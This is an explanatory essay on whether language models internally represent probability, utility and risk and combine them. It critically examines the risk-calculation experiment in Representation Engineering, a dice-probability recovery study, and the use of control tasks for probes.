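# Internal representations of probability, utility and risk in language models, and whether models combine and use them

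## What it means for a model to represent and use probability, utility and risk

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. As it does this, it computes long lists of numbers, from which researchers have learned to read whether a sentence is true, how likely the event it describes is, and how good or bad that event would be for the people involved. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, combines probability with utility, a number for how good an outcome is. It weights the utility of each possible outcome of an action by that outcome's probability, and uses both to calculate how attractive the action is and, on one common definition, how risky.

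In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extracted probability, utility and risk from a model. They found that the risk they calculated from the extracted probability and utility tracked the risk they had extracted directly. Showing that the model itself does this calculation would be a much bigger finding than the correlation, and would need different evidence.

### Hidden states, directions, probes and steering

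A language model first splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and converts each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which process these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token from that token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The vector for "bank" starts out much the same in every text, and the layers gradually add information from earlier words about whether the topic is money or rivers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

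*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) treats a model as two parts, split at one layer. The layers below the split turn text into a hidden state, and the layers above turn the hidden state into output. The hidden state could contain information about probability that the layers above don't use.

Much of this research assumes that a model stores a concept as a direction, so that moving a hidden state one way along a line means more of the concept and moving it the other way means less. It is a working assumption. The survey by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, lists curved surfaces as an alternative. Here is a toy model whose hidden states hold only two numbers:

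| Sentence | Hidden state at the last token |
| --- | --- |
| A meteorite hits the house this year | (−2, −2) |
| The coin lands heads | (0, 0) |
| It rains in Bergen this winter | (2, 2) |

A probe is a simple model that a researcher fits to predict some property from a language model's hidden states, without changing the language model. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. With the weights (0, 1), the sums are −2, 0 and 2, which rank the three events correctly by probability. The weights (1, 0), or any other pair that adds up to one, work equally well, so a researcher can't use these sentences to distinguish between the probes.

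Suppose that the layers above the cut use only the first number to choose between "likely" and "unlikely". Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs. Adding 4 × (1, 0) to the hidden state for the meteorite sentence changes it to (2, −2), so the model writes "likely". Adding 4 × (0, 1) instead changes it to (−2, 2), and the model still writes "unlikely". Both probes read probability perfectly, but only the direction (1, 0) affects which word the model writes.

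Zou and colleagues find their directions without labels. They put each text into a template about the amount of a concept in the text and record the hidden state at the last token. They then take the differences between the hidden states of paired texts and compute the direction along which those differences vary most, called the reading vector. They score a new text for the concept by taking the dot product of its hidden state and the reading vector (multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products).

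### Expected utility in numbers

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that action:

$$EU(A) = \sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* considers whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better.

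If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore needs to know how far apart the outcomes are in utility, as well as their order. Adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes which choice is best, but other order-preserving changes can.

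Zou and colleagues test their concept scores for probability and risk by checking which of two examples scores higher. A direction could pass every such test and still misstate how much the examples differ, which would make its scores unsuitable for computing an expected utility.

### Several quantities under one name

**Probability.** *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) uses texts that imply definite chances, such as 98/197 for "red" and 99/197 for "blue", and compares these with the probabilities that a model gives to the two words as its next word. They do not match well. If the text is about drawing a marble from an urn, the next-word probability of "red" is how likely the model is to continue the text with that word, while the event probability, about 0.497, is the chance of drawing a red marble. The model's confidence in an answer is a third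 quantity. If someone asks for the chance of red and the model answers "98/197", its confidence in that answer might be close to 1 even though red and blue are almost equally likely.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that next-word probabilities would match event probabilities if the training text consisted only of faithful reports of events in their true proportions. It doesn't, because newspapers, for example, report the plane that crashes and ignore the thousands that land. The paper concludes that, unless someone trains a separate estimator, the theoretically sound way to get event probabilities from a model is to have it state them in its output. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats stated probabilities as a channel separate from the token probabilities. They may also differ from whatever a probe finds inside the model.

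Event probability can mean the real chance of an event or the model's own estimate of it. A good test of whether a direction carries the model's estimate is to check cases where the model is wrong, since Harding requires that a representation be able to misrepresent. If a model overestimates the chance of a shark attack, a direction that carries its estimate should give the inflated figure, and the model's answers about swimming should fit that figure. A direction that matches the true frequencies even where the model's answers don't is carrying something other than the model's estimate.

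**Utility.** Classical utilitarians such as Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, whereas most decision theorists now say that an outcome has more utility for an agent if the agent prefers it. Zou and colleagues extract utility using pairs of short scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements, in which one scenario is better than the other. The utility they extract is roughly how pleasant a scenario is for the person in it. A model could represent this without preferring the more pleasant scenario, as a novelist can know how much a villain enjoys his revenge without wanting him to have it. To ascribe a utility function to the model itself, a researcher has to study its choices, including choices between gambles, because choices between sure outcomes give only a ranking.

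**Risk.** In ordinary speech the word means danger, the possibility that something bad happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists technical senses as well, among them the probability of the bad event and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. Zou and colleagues use a version of the second, expected loss:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max(0, -U(s'))\right]$$

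Here s is the situation, a the action and s′ a possible consequence. Outcomes with positive utility count as zero, and each bad outcome counts by how bad it is and how likely. Economists who study investments often mean the spread of outcomes instead, for which the usual measure is the standard deviation. Three made-up bets, with stakes in units of utility, show how far these measures diverge:

| Bet | Expected utility | Probability of a loss | Expected loss | Standard deviation |
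| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even odds: win 10 or lose 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| One chance in ten of losing 20, otherwise nothing | −2 | 0.1 | 2 | 6 |
| Even odds: win 14 or nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Adding 4 to both outcomes of the bet to win 10 or lose 4 gives the bet to win 14 or nothing. Adding a constant to all outcomes changes neither their spread nor comparisons of expected utility, but here it lowers the expected loss from 2 to 0. Expected loss depends on where zero lies, and a concept score of zero does not necessarily mark an outcome that is neither good nor bad.

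Risk attitude is a property of the chooser, not of the bet. Take a ticket with an even chance of 10 units of utility or nothing, which has an expected utility of 5. Someone who would just as happily have 3 units for sure is risk averse, and someone who would swap it only for 5 or more is risk neutral. The encyclopedia distinguishes this kind of caution from pessimism, which is the belief that bad outcomes are more likely than they are. A person who values an even chance of €100 at only €30 may not be risk averse in this sense, because €30 may give them half as much utility as €100. So if steering makes a model turn down bets, it may have changed the model's willingness to gamble, the probability the model assigns to a loss, or the utility it assigns to the prize.

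### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that a quantity is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can predict it from the model's hidden states on texts the probe was not fitted to. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy, distinguishes states that carry information, states that carry useful information in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. Success with a linear probe places a state in the second group, because it shows that a simple decoder could extract the information. It doesn't show whether any part of the system does so. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that a probe's performance depends on the choice of probe and test set as well as on the model.

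A stronger claim is that extracted quantities *predict one another*, for instance that probability multiplied by utility predicts the risk score. This doesn't follow from decodability, since two directions can each rank texts well while the spacing and zero points of their scores make the product a poor predictor of risk. Experimenters test the claim by recombination, which means calculating the product outside the model, and they need to compare it with simpler predictors. For example, a story about a house fire will probably score low on utility and high on risk whatever its probability, so a comparison with utility alone is needed to show whether including probability improves the prediction.

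Another claim is that changing a quantity inside the model *changes the output*. Correlations between readings can't establish this, because all the readings could come from directions like (0, 1) in the toy model. A researcher has to intervene, by steering or by removal, and show that the effect is larger than that of a random direction of the same length. Even then, it may still be unclear what the direction represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of frogs catching prey, where researchers have found the states that drive the behaviour but people still debate what those states represent. Similarly, a direction that makes all text gloomier would also lower a model's stated chance of success, but calling it a probability direction would be a mistake.

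The strongest claim is causal composition, in which the model itself combines probability and utility into a third quantity that drives its output. Steering each of them separately can't show this, because probability and prize might each make the model more likely to accept a bet through separate routes whose effects add up. Raising the chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.6 increases the expected value of a prize of 10 by 4 and that of a prize of 100 by 40, whereas additive effects would produce the same change for both prizes. A convincing test would therefore vary both quantities inside the model, check that the output follows their product, and find where the product appears. The natural method is interchange intervention, which replaces part of a hidden state with the same part from another input.

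### Correlation, manipulation, termination and recovery

Zou and colleagues name four kinds of experiment for judging a direction, including correlation and manipulation. *Correlation* experiments measure how accurately the direction predicts the concept on familiar and unfamiliar data. They give evidence about decodability and, when they compare two extracted quantities, about whether these predict one another. *Manipulation* experiments strengthen or suppress the activity along the direction and compare the output with a baseline. They are the basic test of whether changing the quantity changes the output.

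*Termination* experiments remove the activity and look for a loss of performance, as a neuroscientist studies the effects of a lesion. They ask whether the activity is necessary. The usual operation is projection, which subtracts from a hidden state R its component along the direction v:

$$R' = R - \frac{R^{\top}v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

In the toy model, projecting out (0, 1) turns the meteorite's (−2, −2) into (−2, 0), and the answer stays "unlikely". Projecting out (1, 0) gives (0, −2), which removes the only number the answer depends on. *Recovery* experiments remove the concept completely, then put back only the activity that the researcher has identified, to test whether it is sufficient to restore performance. Removal and recovery both bear on the same claim as manipulation and make it more exact. Recovery is the most demanding, because any trace of the concept that survives the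 removal spoils the result. Zou and colleagues rely mainly on correlation and manipulation.

Their comparison of ways to find a utility direction in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B shows that a direction can pass one test and fail another. For the manipulation test, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle, had the model continue each one while they steered it up or down, and used a sentiment classifier to check whether the upward version was more positive. Logistic regression, a standard supervised probe, gave the direction with the highest accuracy in the correlation test, but steering along it had little or no effect. Another method, which they call prompt difference, did well on both the correlation and manipulation tests, but removing its direction caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, perhaps because the model holds the same information in more than one place. The simple difference between the average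 hidden states of good and bad scenarios did best across the three tests. However, the manipulation test only measured the tone of the model's continuations, so it doesn't show that steering along this direction would change the model's choices.

As Zou and colleagues describe them, all four kinds of experiment test one concept at a time. A direction for probability and a direction for utility could therefore each pass all four, even if the model never multiplies probability by utility.

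## Calculating risk from extracted probability and utility

Zou and colleagues came closest to testing how concepts combine in their experiment on risk, which used LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They calculated the risk of various actions from the probability and utility scores of each action's possible consequences. The calculated risk tended to be higher for actions that scored higher along the risk direction. This correlation has several possible explanations, most of which don't require the model to multiply anything.

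### Extracting the three directions

Zou and colleagues call their method linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scanning. Their prompt template for risk contains an instruction to consider the amount of risk in a scenario, then the scenario, then the unfinished sentence "The amount of risk in the scenario is". The template for probability is the same except for the name of the concept. They record the hidden state at the last token, "is", because the model uses that state to predict how the sentence continues. For utility, the template refers to the happiness of the scenario. Accuracy on the utility data was much lower without the template.

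The method normalises the differences between the hidden states of paired texts before finding the direction along which they vary most. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark that includes this method, spell out the normalisation as dividing each difference by its length. If the two hidden states in pair i are h and h′, the difference and the reading vector v are:

$$D_i=\frac{h_i-h'_i}{\lVert h_i-h'_i\rVert},\qquad v=\underset{\lVert v\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\ \operatorname{Var}_i\left(v^{\top}D_i\right)$$

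The vector v is the first principal component of the differences. If the texts in each pair differ only in how likely their events are, most of the variation should lie along a direction for probability. The likelier event must come first in some pairs and second in others. If it always came first, the differences would all point the same way and vary little along that direction, so the first component could miss it.

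The component follows whatever varies most between the texts, which may not be the concept named in the template. On question-answering benchmarks, Zou and colleagues found that a small fraction of runs did much worse than average because the sampled texts happened to vary in some superficial feature. They call the method unsupervised, but they use labels to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction corresponds to more of the concept.

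Zou and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to generate the texts for probability and risk. For risk, they prompted it for a background event and three actions that someone might take next, one very risky, one moderately risky and one not risky, with no mention of how the actions turned out. For probability, they prompted it for sets of four events ranging from highly likely to highly unlikely, some with a shared background and some without. The meaning of "risk" in these texts therefore depends on how GPT-3.5 interpreted the word "risky", which is probably closer to everyday danger than to expected loss. They used 50 pairs to find each direction and another 25 to choose the layer. For utility, they used scenarios from ETHICS instead of generated texts.

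They tested each direction on new pairs of texts, counting how often the text with more of the concept scored higher. Accuracy was 92.6% for probability, 90.7% for risk and 81.0% for utility, compared with 50% for guessing.

As a baseline for reading hidden states, Zou and colleagues asked the model to pick a phrase for the amount of the concept, such as "very low" or "somewhat high". They write that their readings of probability and risk often beat this baseline, especially in smaller models, but their table of results has one accuracy per concept and none for the baseline. For utility, they report both accuracies in a separate test, and the difference is small. In LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, the reading was right 80.4% of the time and the phrases 78.7%, while in the 70B version the reading was right 79.4% of the time and the phrases 83.9%.

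That test also included misleading prompts, in which the user suggests a random answer about the scenario's happiness. In the 13B model, these prompts lowered the accuracy of readings taken at the last token, the method's default, from 80.4% to 71.7%. The accuracy of readings taken at the word "happiness" in the template fell only from 78.6% to 76.9%. The hidden state at the last token seems to contain a good deal of information about the answer the model is about to give, as well as about the scenario.

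### From scores to a risk value

The definition of risk that Zou and colleagues use is expected loss, E[max(0, −U(s′))], which requires a list of possible consequences s′. They had Vicuna-33B, a larger open model, write the five most plausible consequences of each action, because it wrote more realistic ones. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B then supplied a probability score q and a utility score u for each consequence. Since a probability score can be any number, including a negative one, they treated the five scores as logits. These are numbers that the softmax function turns into positive weights adding up to one:

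$$p_i=\frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}e^{q_j}},\qquad \text{calculated risk}=\sum_{i=1}^{5}p_i\,\max(0,-u_i)$$

Here is an invented example, in which the action is lending a car to a neighbour:

| Consequence | Probability score | Weight | Utility score | Loss | Weight × loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He returns it with a full tank | 1 | 0.429 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| He returns it on time | 0.5 | 0.260 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
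| He returns it a day late | 0 | 0.158 | −1 | 1 | 0.158 |
| He dents the door | −0.5 | 0.096 | −2 | 2 | 0.191 |
| He crashes it | −1 | 0.058 | −4 | 4 | 0.232 |

The calculated risk is the sum of the last column, about 0.58. If all five consequences were equally probable, it would be (1 + 2 + 4)/5 = 1.4, so the probability scores can change the result a lot.

When Zou and colleagues did this for their actions, most of the calculated risks were small and a few were very large, so they took logarithms before plotting the risks against the scores along the risk direction. They report a clear linear correlation, particularly in the earlier layers. They don't give a correlation coefficient in the text or the plot's caption, and they don't state in the text how many actions they used. Without those numbers, it's hard to judge how strong the relationship is, or how much weaker it gets in later layers.

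### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary scale

A concept score has no natural units. To see how much this matters, compare lending the car with a second invented action, selling it for slightly less than it's worth. Suppose that all five consequences of selling have a utility score of −0.7, so that the calculated risk is 0.7 whatever their probabilities. The table shows what happens to both actions when the scores change in ways that leave every pairwise accuracy exactly as it was, and then when all the probabilities are equal:

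| Change to the scores | Risk of lending the car | Risk of selling it cheaply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Double every utility | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| Add 1 to every utility | 0.27 | 0 |
| Add 1 to every probability score | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Double every probability score | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Halve every probability score | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Make all probabilities equal | 1.40 | 0.70 |

Doubling every utility doubles every risk, which adds the same amount to every logarithm and leaves the correlation unchanged. Adding a constant to the probability scores has no effect, because the softmax cancels it. But either adding 1 to every utility or halving the probability scores makes lending the riskier action. The calculation therefore depends on where zero lies on the utility scale and how widely the probability scores spread, and the accuracy tests check neither.

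The training texts determine where zero lies, because Zou and colleagues normalise each new hidden state using parameters from the training phase. If this means subtracting the training average, a utility score of zero marks a scenario about as happy as the average one in the training set, and any less happy consequence counts as a loss. Cheerful training scenarios would therefore make many ordinary consequences look like losses. If all of an action's consequences score above zero, its calculated risk is exactly 0, which has no logarithm. In describing the experiment, Zou and colleagues don't say what happened to such actions.

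Each transformer layer adds to the residual stream, so hidden states usually get longer from one layer to the next, and their dot products with a unit vector tend to spread out. The probability scores therefore tend to be closer together in the earlier layers, and unless the normalisation corrects for this, the five weights will be closer to equal there. The correlation was clearest in those layers, so it may have been clearest where the probability scores had the least effect on the calculated risk. Zou and colleagues don't report the weights, which would show whether this happened.

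Asking for the five *most plausible* consequences probably narrows the range of the probability scores further. It also leaves out rare disasters, which are much of what people mean by risk. For example, the five most plausible consequences of driving without a seat belt probably all involve arriving safely. The softmax makes the five weights add up to one whether the list covers nearly everything that could happen or very little of it.

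### The multiplication happens outside the model

For each action, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B produced eleven numbers: five probability scores, five utility scores and a direct risk score. The scores came from separate runs with separate prompts. After the runs, the experimenters' code combined the probability and utility scores by multiplying and adding.

The prompt about an action's risk didn't include Vicuna's five consequences. To do the same calculation itself, the model would have had to generate its own consequences, assess how likely and how bad each one was, and combine the results, all in the layers below the one that Zou and colleagues read. This may be possible, but there is a simpler explanation. The model's training text contains many human judgements about which actions are risky, and people often make such judgements by considering what might go wrong and how likely it is. A model that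 learned these judgements directly would give risk scores that agree with its probability and utility scores, just as a printed list of insurance premiums tracks expected losses because actuaries did the multiplication beforehand.

*Before the Choice* (2026), which studies whether models represent options they don't take, gives three reasons why a researcher might be able to read a property from a hidden state. The model may have encoded the relevant relations in the world, it may have computed the property during the run, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct it. The same applies to risk, and a correlation between scores is consistent with all three explanations. The experiment also doesn't connect the risk score to anything the model then writes. As *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) points out, a model can encode a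 belief in its hidden states without using it to reach its answer.

Taking logarithms makes the test less informative about multiplication in particular. Suppose that one bad consequence accounts for most of an action's calculated risk. The risk is then roughly its probability times its loss, and

$$\log(p\times\text{loss})=\log p+\log(\text{loss})$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so a risk direction that merely added a signal for "likely" to a signal for "bad" would line up with the logged values quite well. This makes it much harder to distinguish adding from multiplying, which a test of composition needs to do.

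The consequences Vicuna writes also reflect which actions it associates with danger, and this affects their utility scores. For example, a model will write about crashes and near misses when asked what happens after someone overtakes on a blind bend, but not after someone waters the plants. Some of the correlation may only show that Vicuna-33B and LLaMA-2-Chat-13B associate the same actions with danger, which is unsurprising in two models trained on large amounts of human text.

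### A shared good–bad direction

The rival explanation that I'd expect many researchers to reach for first needs no probabilities at all.

If the utility and risk directions are both mostly a general good–bad direction, with the sign reversed for risk, an action that seems bad would get a high risk score. Its calculated risk would also be high, because Vicuna would write mostly bad consequences for it, and these would get low utility scores.

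The probability scores hardly matter to this argument. If every utility falls by a small amount δ, the calculated risk rises by δ times the total weight of the consequences that count as losses:

$$\Delta\,\text{risk}=\delta\sum_{i:\,u_i<0}p_i$$

For lending the car, that total weight is 0.31 with the softmax weights and 0.6 with equal weights. It can't be negative, whatever the weights are, so worse consequences raise the calculated risk even if random numbers replace the probability scores.

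There is good evidence that models have such a direction. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) used pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly or soft and hard, to build 32 directions in the hidden states of two Llama models. They compared these directions with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on the same scales. The first three components explained more than 45% of the variance among the directions in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with about 9% for any three components if the directions were all at right angles. The first component corresponded closely to good versus bad. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

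The overlap also affected what the models wrote. When Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a word along one direction, the model's ratings of that word on other scales shifted too, and the shift was larger for scales whose directions were at a smaller angle to the steered one. These side effects were much weaker in the 70B model, but so were the intended effects, so they attributed the difference to the model's general resistance to steering. They mention the possibility that "safe-dangerous" and "good-bad" share a small subspace. Their study also used single words, whereas Zou and colleagues used whole scenarios.

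The method of extraction makes an overlap more likely, because the first principal component is the direction of greatest variation. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), for example, which used about 450 unlabelled sentences in nine emotion categories, the category averages varied most along valence, meaning how positive or negative something is. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports a similar result for two other models, with correlations of about 0.7 between the first component and human valence ratings in one of them, although the direction changed from layer to layer. Valence is easier to find in some models than in others. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), seven of 14 models had a direction that correlated above 0.85 with a behavioural measure of valence, and three small, older ones had none that the method could detect.

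A shared direction would also help explain why the correlation was clearest in the earlier layers. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found much the same structure in tokens' initial vectors, before any layer has processed them. Three components kept 40 to 55% of the variance across 28 scales. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, found that early layers process negative outcomes and middle to late layers process positive ones. The risk formula counts only negative outcomes. A model that worked out consequences and weighed them would presumably need more layers. This evidence is suggestive at best, since "earlier" is a relative term and the studies used different models.

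However, Zou and colleagues extracted utility and risk with different templates and from different texts. The risk texts compared actions taken against the same background, so the risk direction can't only be tracking whether the setting is grim, though it could still be tracking which action sounds worse. Calling such a direction "good–bad" may also be too simple. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a good–bad direction in a maze task and found that its reading depended on how the model had learned of an outcome as well as on whether the outcome was good.

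### Controls that would separate the explanations

Zou and colleagues could have tested the role of probability with the scores they already had. They could have recalculated the correlation after giving all five consequences a weight of 0.2, or after shuffling the probability scores among the five consequences of each action. For lending the car, different orders give calculated risks between 0.58 and 2.39, with an average of 1.4, so shuffling would substantially lower the correlation if the probability scores contained information that the risk direction shares. If the correlation stayed the same, the probability scores would have contributed nothing to it.

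A further test, of utility alone, would leave out the consequences, score each action directly along the utility direction, and check how well that score predicts the action's risk score. Another useful test would apply the utility direction to the GPT-3.5 pairs about risk. An accuracy close to the risk direction's own 90.7% would suggest that utility and risk share a direction. The angle between the two reading vectors would also be easy to report.

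Simple text embeddings would also make a good baseline. These are vectors that represent words or texts based on the contexts they appear in, and they contain information about danger. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, found initial evidence that classifiers could use word vectors to identify dangerous things, though not properties such as colour. Bhatia (2019), in *Predicting Risk Perception*, used the distribution of words in text to predict how risky people consider things, including some that weren't in the training data. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, did related work on 1,004 sources of risk, from vaccination to nuclear energy. If a simple embedding of the action predicted LLaMA's risk score as well as the calculated risk does, word associations would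 be enough to explain the result.

None of these controls would address the problem that the consequences came from Vicuna. To avoid it, the experimenters could write the texts themselves and vary the stated chance and the size of the loss independently, for instance a 1% or 50% chance of losing €10 or €1,000. If risk is calculated by multiplication, raising the chance from 1% to 50% should add a hundred times as much risk for the larger sum (€490 against €4.90, if utility is proportional to money). A general good–bad direction might respond to both the chance and the sum, but there is no reason to expect that pattern from it. The comparison would have to use the risks themselves, not their logarithms, and a risk score in which equal steps represent roughly equal differences in risk.

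Searches of preprints up to November 2026 found no replication of the risk calculation on a newer model, with or without these controls, though one may exist elsewhere. Wu and colleagues later compared the extraction method with simpler techniques on two Gemma-2 models, using 500 concepts per task. They found that methods such as the difference between average hidden states were best at detecting concepts. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how to change Gemma-2-9B's choices between gambles and its ratings of everyday risks, but doesn't calculate risk from separate readings of probability and utility.

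## Reading probability and value from hidden states

The reading vectors that Zou and colleagues extracted give scores that rank events, but the scores have no natural zero or scale. Two later studies tried to recover numbers with a fixed meaning. One recovered the probabilities of dice rolls, and the other recovered a model's chance of answering a question correctly and treated it as the *value* of the model's current state.

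### Training on the rule that probabilities sum to one

If a model estimates, in separate conversations, the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't, the two numbers often don't add up to one. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for a more coherent pair of numbers in the hidden states.

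They wrote 1,728 questions about dice, such as the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, and paired each with a question about the complementary event, here rolling anything other than a 5. For each question they recorded the hidden state of Gemma-2-9b-instruct, an open Google model, at the last token of the final layer. They then trained a separate network, a variational autoencoder, on these hidden states. Its encoder compresses a hidden state into ten numbers, called latent variables, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them. Training alternated between two steps:

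1. Encode the hidden state for a question, decode it again, and adjust the network so that the result is closer to the original. A penalty keeps the latent variables near a bell curve centred on zero.
2. Encode the hidden state, flip the sign of the first latent variable, z₁, leave the other nine alone, and decode. Adjust the network so that the result is closer to the hidden state for the *complementary* question.

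The second step works best if z₁ carries whatever reverses between an event and its complement, while the other nine variables carry what the two questions share, such as the number of dice. Log odds reverse in this way. The log odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is −1.61 for rolling a 5 and +1.61 for rolling anything else. Zhu and colleagues therefore interpret z₁ as log odds and, apart from a fixed rescaling, convert it to a probability with the formula

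$$P_{\text{recovered}}=\frac{e^{z_1}}{1+e^{z_1}}$$

which turns −1.61 into 0.167 and +1.61 into 0.833. The training used neither the true probabilities nor the ones the model states when asked.

The test set had 480 further questions about combinations of dice that were absent from the training set, such as six rolls of a six-sided die. Incoherence in the table is the average distance between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities in a pair.

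| Method | Incoherence | Correlation with true probability | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model states a probability | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Same, with each pair divided by its sum | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered with both steps | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-flipping step | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

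The version without sign-flipping is an ordinary autoencoder with the same settings. None of its ten variables clearly reversed between an event and its complement, so Zhu and colleagues used the one that came closest. Its incoherence was nine times that of the sign-flipping version, but its correlation with the true probabilities on new dice was almost the same. The correlations differed more on the training questions (0.83 against 0.76).

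The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. Dividing each pair of stated probabilities by their sum, which requires no access to the hidden states, worked about as well. Putting both questions into one prompt and letting the model reason before answering worked better, with incoherence near zero and a correlation of 0.81. In Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, recovery lowered incoherence from 0.24 to 0.07 but slightly raised the error. The hidden states yielded no more accurate estimates than the text did, so these results give little support to Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that models may lose important information when they put a probability into words.

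The recovered probabilities also had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated ones. Since the autoencoder reads the last token's final hidden state, the recovered number could be the answer that the model is about to write. At layer 37, a little before the end, the recovered probabilities matched the true ones (0.89) more closely than they matched the stated ones (0.80), but in seven of the eight other layers that Zhu and colleagues tried, they matched the stated ones more closely.

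### Why the coherence is weak evidence

When a model's stated probabilities for an event and its complement add up to one, that is some evidence that the model relates the two questions to each other, since nobody adjusted the numbers to fit. The recovered probabilities are different, because the training pushes z₁ towards opposite values for the two questions. Low incoherence on new dice shows that the encoder learned to do this for questions it hadn't seen. That is mostly a fact about the encoder. And if a researcher obtains the complement's probability by flipping the sign of z₁, the sum is exactly one for any z₁ at all:

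$$\frac{e^{z_1}}{1+e^{z_1}}+\frac{e^{-z_1}}{1+e^{-z_1}}=1$$

Running the same procedure on pairs of questions in English and French would probably make z₁ mark the language. The formula would then turn z₁ into two numbers that add up to about one, but neither would be the probability of anything. In the dice data, a variable that only marked whether a question contains the words "other than" could be just as coherent.

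The results for different layers show the same gap between coherence and accuracy. Incoherence was lowest at layer 10 (0.014), where the correlation with the true probabilities was weakest, at −0.47. The correlation was negative at layer 25 and at every earlier layer tested. This is probably because −z₁ satisfies the constraint whenever z₁ does, so training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "likely". Researchers need some known probabilities to tell which end it is.

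The evidence that z₁ carries probability is therefore its correlation with the true chances, which the training didn't use. To test coherence, researchers would need a rule that the training left out. For example, the probabilities that two dice add up to less than 7, exactly 7 and more than 7 should sum to one, and the probability of a total above 8 should never exceed that of a total above 7. Zhu and colleagues propose using rules about combined events as additional training constraints, but I think the rules would be more useful as tests.

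### Probes trained on random labels

The linear probe was almost perfect on the training questions but did worst on new dice, even though it was the only method trained on the true probabilities. Overfitting explains the gap. The training set had at most 3,456 hidden states, counting the complements, and each hidden state in Gemma-2-9b has 3,584 coordinates. A linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Its failure on new dice therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a linear direction for probability, since a probe with fewer free weights might have found one.

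Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their main example was a probe that identifies parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

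| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on memorisation. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second were more selective.

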